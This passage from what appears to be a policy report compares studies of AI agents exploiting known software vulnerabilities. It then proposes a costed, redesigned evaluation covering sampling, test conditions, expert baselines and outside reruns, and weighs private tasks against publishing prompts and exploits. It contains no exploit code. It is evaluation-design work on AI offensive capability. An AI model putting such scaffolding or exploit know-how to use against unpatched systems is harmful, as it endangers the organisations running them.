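| ExploitGym | 898 tasks; fixed information; a comparison with defences on and off | One run per task; unknown number of flaws that can be exploited |
| Anthropic's Firefox test | Answers kept out of reach; up to 50 runs per flaw | 18 flaws in one component; a developer testing its own models |
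| Seah and colleagues | One setting changed at a time; ten runs per task; teams from several governments | Designed to study methods, not to measure what models can do |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Independent of the developer; 12 runs; a design reviewed by outside experts; setup error disclosed | One network, with no security team responding |
| Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra | Outside firm; 226 challenges on real products; same challenges for the older model | Number of attempts unpublished |
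| NIST on Kimi K3 | Two government institutes; confidence intervals | Exploit tasks from a single program |
| Heelan's QuickJS experiment | No exploit to copy; code and raw output published | One flaw |

Heelan's experiment and Zero Energy are enough to show that a model can do something, but either would be a poor basis for estimating a success rate. None of the eight studies draws its tasks at random from a defined population. CVE-Bench comes closest, because its developers considered every CVE from a six-week period before filtering them.

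### The 15-vulnerability study, redesigned

Fang and colleagues studied how well an agent can exploit known flaws. To support a claim about the agent's success rate, a new version of their study would start from a list of every open-source vulnerability added to the CVE catalogue in one year. The team would sort the list into groups, such as web applications, memory errors in C and C++ programs, and flaws in code packages, then draw at random from each group in proportion to its size. This stratified random sample prevents a draw made up almost entirely of web flaws.

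The team has to draw its sample of entries before anyone tries to reproduce a flaw. ExploitGym kept 46% of its browser candidates, and at that rate the team would have to draw about 440 entries to get 200 working tasks. It would publish its reason for dropping each of the other 240. The results would still apply only to flaws the team could reproduce. If an agent exploited 60% of the 200, its success rate on all 440 could be anywhere from 27% to 82%, depending on how it would have done on the other 240.

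Each agent would attempt every task in four conditions:

1. It has only the running target.
2. It has the target and the CVE description.
3. It has the description and can search the web.
4. It has the description and the fix, without the web.

Comparing the second and third conditions would settle whether the agent wrote its exploits or found them, a question Rohlf raised in 2024. Web access should run through a system that records every request and lets the agent read pages but not post anything. The team would test two agents, one built on a leading model and one on an older model, with five runs per condition as in the original study, for a total of 8,000 runs. It would keep every transcript and record what each working exploit cost. Recording cost would also follow a recommendation from David Slater of the security company Armadin, who told Axios that the next generation of tests should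 measure the effort or cost of an attack.

A full year of flaws will include some that were in the newest model's training data. The team can compare results on flaws from before and after the model's training cutoff, but if only 50 of the 200 flaws are newer, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. A comparison that imprecise would detect wholesale memorisation but miss subtler effects.

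The study would run standard tools such as sqlmap and Metasploit, wherever they apply, on the same targets and with the same time limits as the agent. Timing experts on all 200 tasks would cost too much, so two experts would each attempt a random 40, with up to eight hours per task. Comparing the agent with the tools and the experts would show what it adds to what attackers already have.

Before the first run, the team would give its analysis plan to someone outside the team. The plan would name the main result, for instance the single-run success rate when agents have the vulnerability description but no web access, and set the rules for discarding a broken task. Four conditions, two agents and two ways of counting success give 16 possible main results, and a team that chooses among them afterwards will be tempted to pick the most striking. The team would tune its agents on CVE-Bench and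 keep its own tasks for the final test.

Finally, an outside group would rerun 40 randomly chosen tasks with one agent in two conditions and regrade 200 transcripts drawn from both passes and failures. If the original grader was wrong about 5% of the time, regrading 200 transcripts would estimate that error rate to within about three percentage points.

The cost estimate below assumes $100 an hour for skilled labour, twice the rate Fang and colleagues used, and $10 per run, the average AISI paid for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. The time to build each task is the figure CVE-Bench reports.

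| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that fail | 240, at an assumed 3 hours each | $72,000 |
| Building tasks | 200, at 5 to 24 hours each | $100,000 to $480,000 |
| Agent runs | 8,000 | $80,000 |
| Expert attempts | 80, of up to 8 hours | Up to $64,000 |
| Outside rerun and regrading | 400 runs and an assumed 200 hours | $24,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $340,000 to $720,000** |

The original 75 runs with descriptions cost about $264, not counting the researchers' time. The more expensive study would narrow the Wilson interval for an 87% success rate from 62%–96% to 82%–91%. It could also reliably detect a gap of about eight percentage points between two agents, instead of about 28. A cheaper version with 100 tasks, one agent and only the second and third conditions would cost roughly $95,000 to $285,000, excluding experts and outside checks, and would still be enough to answer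 the question about web search.

These figures are rough, and the labour may already cost less, because agents could probably do much of the setup while people check it. Models of late 2026 might also exploit nearly every flaw described to them. In that case, the team would learn most about the differences between models from the first condition, which provides only the target.

### Rigour against speed

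Ten people would need between one and just over three months to build those 200 tasks, and METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Stanford has given a similar warning, according to Axios, that tests designed to stay hard for years now last only months. By the time a careful study is finished, the developer could easily have replaced the model it tested.

But most of the slow work does not depend on the model. An evaluator who keeps a bank of finished tasks can test a new model as soon as it arrives. With the design above, that takes 4,000 runs, or about $40,000, and many of them can run at once. Replacing 50 tasks every quarter would cost $25,000 to $120,000 in building time, plus the cost of failed candidates. Retaining the other 150 tasks and rerunning an older model on the new ones would keep scores comparable between quarters. However, a bank drawn from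 an ordinary year's flaws contains few hardened targets, so it would be of little use for deciding whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level.

Evaluators can also report in stages. They can publish a verified success within days, a success rate some weeks later, and an outside rerun after that. OpenAI's two announcements about GPT-6 Astra followed roughly this pattern. But the first stage gets most of the attention, and the developer may release the model before the last. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its rating. Evaluators should therefore state which claim each stage supports, so that nobody quotes an early demonstration as a success rate.

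### Private tasks and confidential reruns

Keeping tasks private is the obvious way to stop them leaking into training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. Cyber evaluators will therefore have to build their own private tests.

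Keeping a bank of test tasks private protects less in this field than in others, because the CVE entries and fixes are public and future models will train on them, even if the evaluator hides the test environments and reference exploits. For one-day vulnerabilities, using flaws disclosed after each model's training cutoff protects better than secrecy. Private tasks also do not get the kind of outside audit that found faulty graders in CVE-Bench and CyberGym. When an evaluator tests a commercial model through the developer's service, the tasks go to the developer's computers.

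Confidential reruns could deal with part of this. An outside group would check the tasks and repeat some of the runs in confidence, then publish its findings. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to allow evaluations while protecting both the developer's model and the data owner's material. Their agreement covers AI measurement in general, and a simulated company network is much harder to move between organisations than a set of questions. Readers would also have to trust the outside group, so a rerun helps only if the developer neither chose the group nor pays it.

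### What attackers could learn

OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish their prompts. A similar request would be better justified today, because a working scaffold for a strong model could save an attacker real effort. Publishing finished exploits is riskier still while many organisations have yet to patch the vulnerability. Most of the disclosures in the table carry no such risk, including how the team selected its tasks, which ones it dropped, how many runs each agent had and which runs passed.

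For the rest, evaluators can give full transcripts to vetted reviewers immediately and publish them once most users have installed the fixes. Some systems never get fixed, so any publication date is a compromise, and a team that has moved on to the next model may never publish the full transcripts.

The federation's proposal for the classified US tests works on the same principle. It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessors could catch a broken grader or a badly chosen task without making either public, but this would not help companies that need to know the threshold. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026),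 a coalition from the left and the right wants the whole framework published, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that the biggest firms received.
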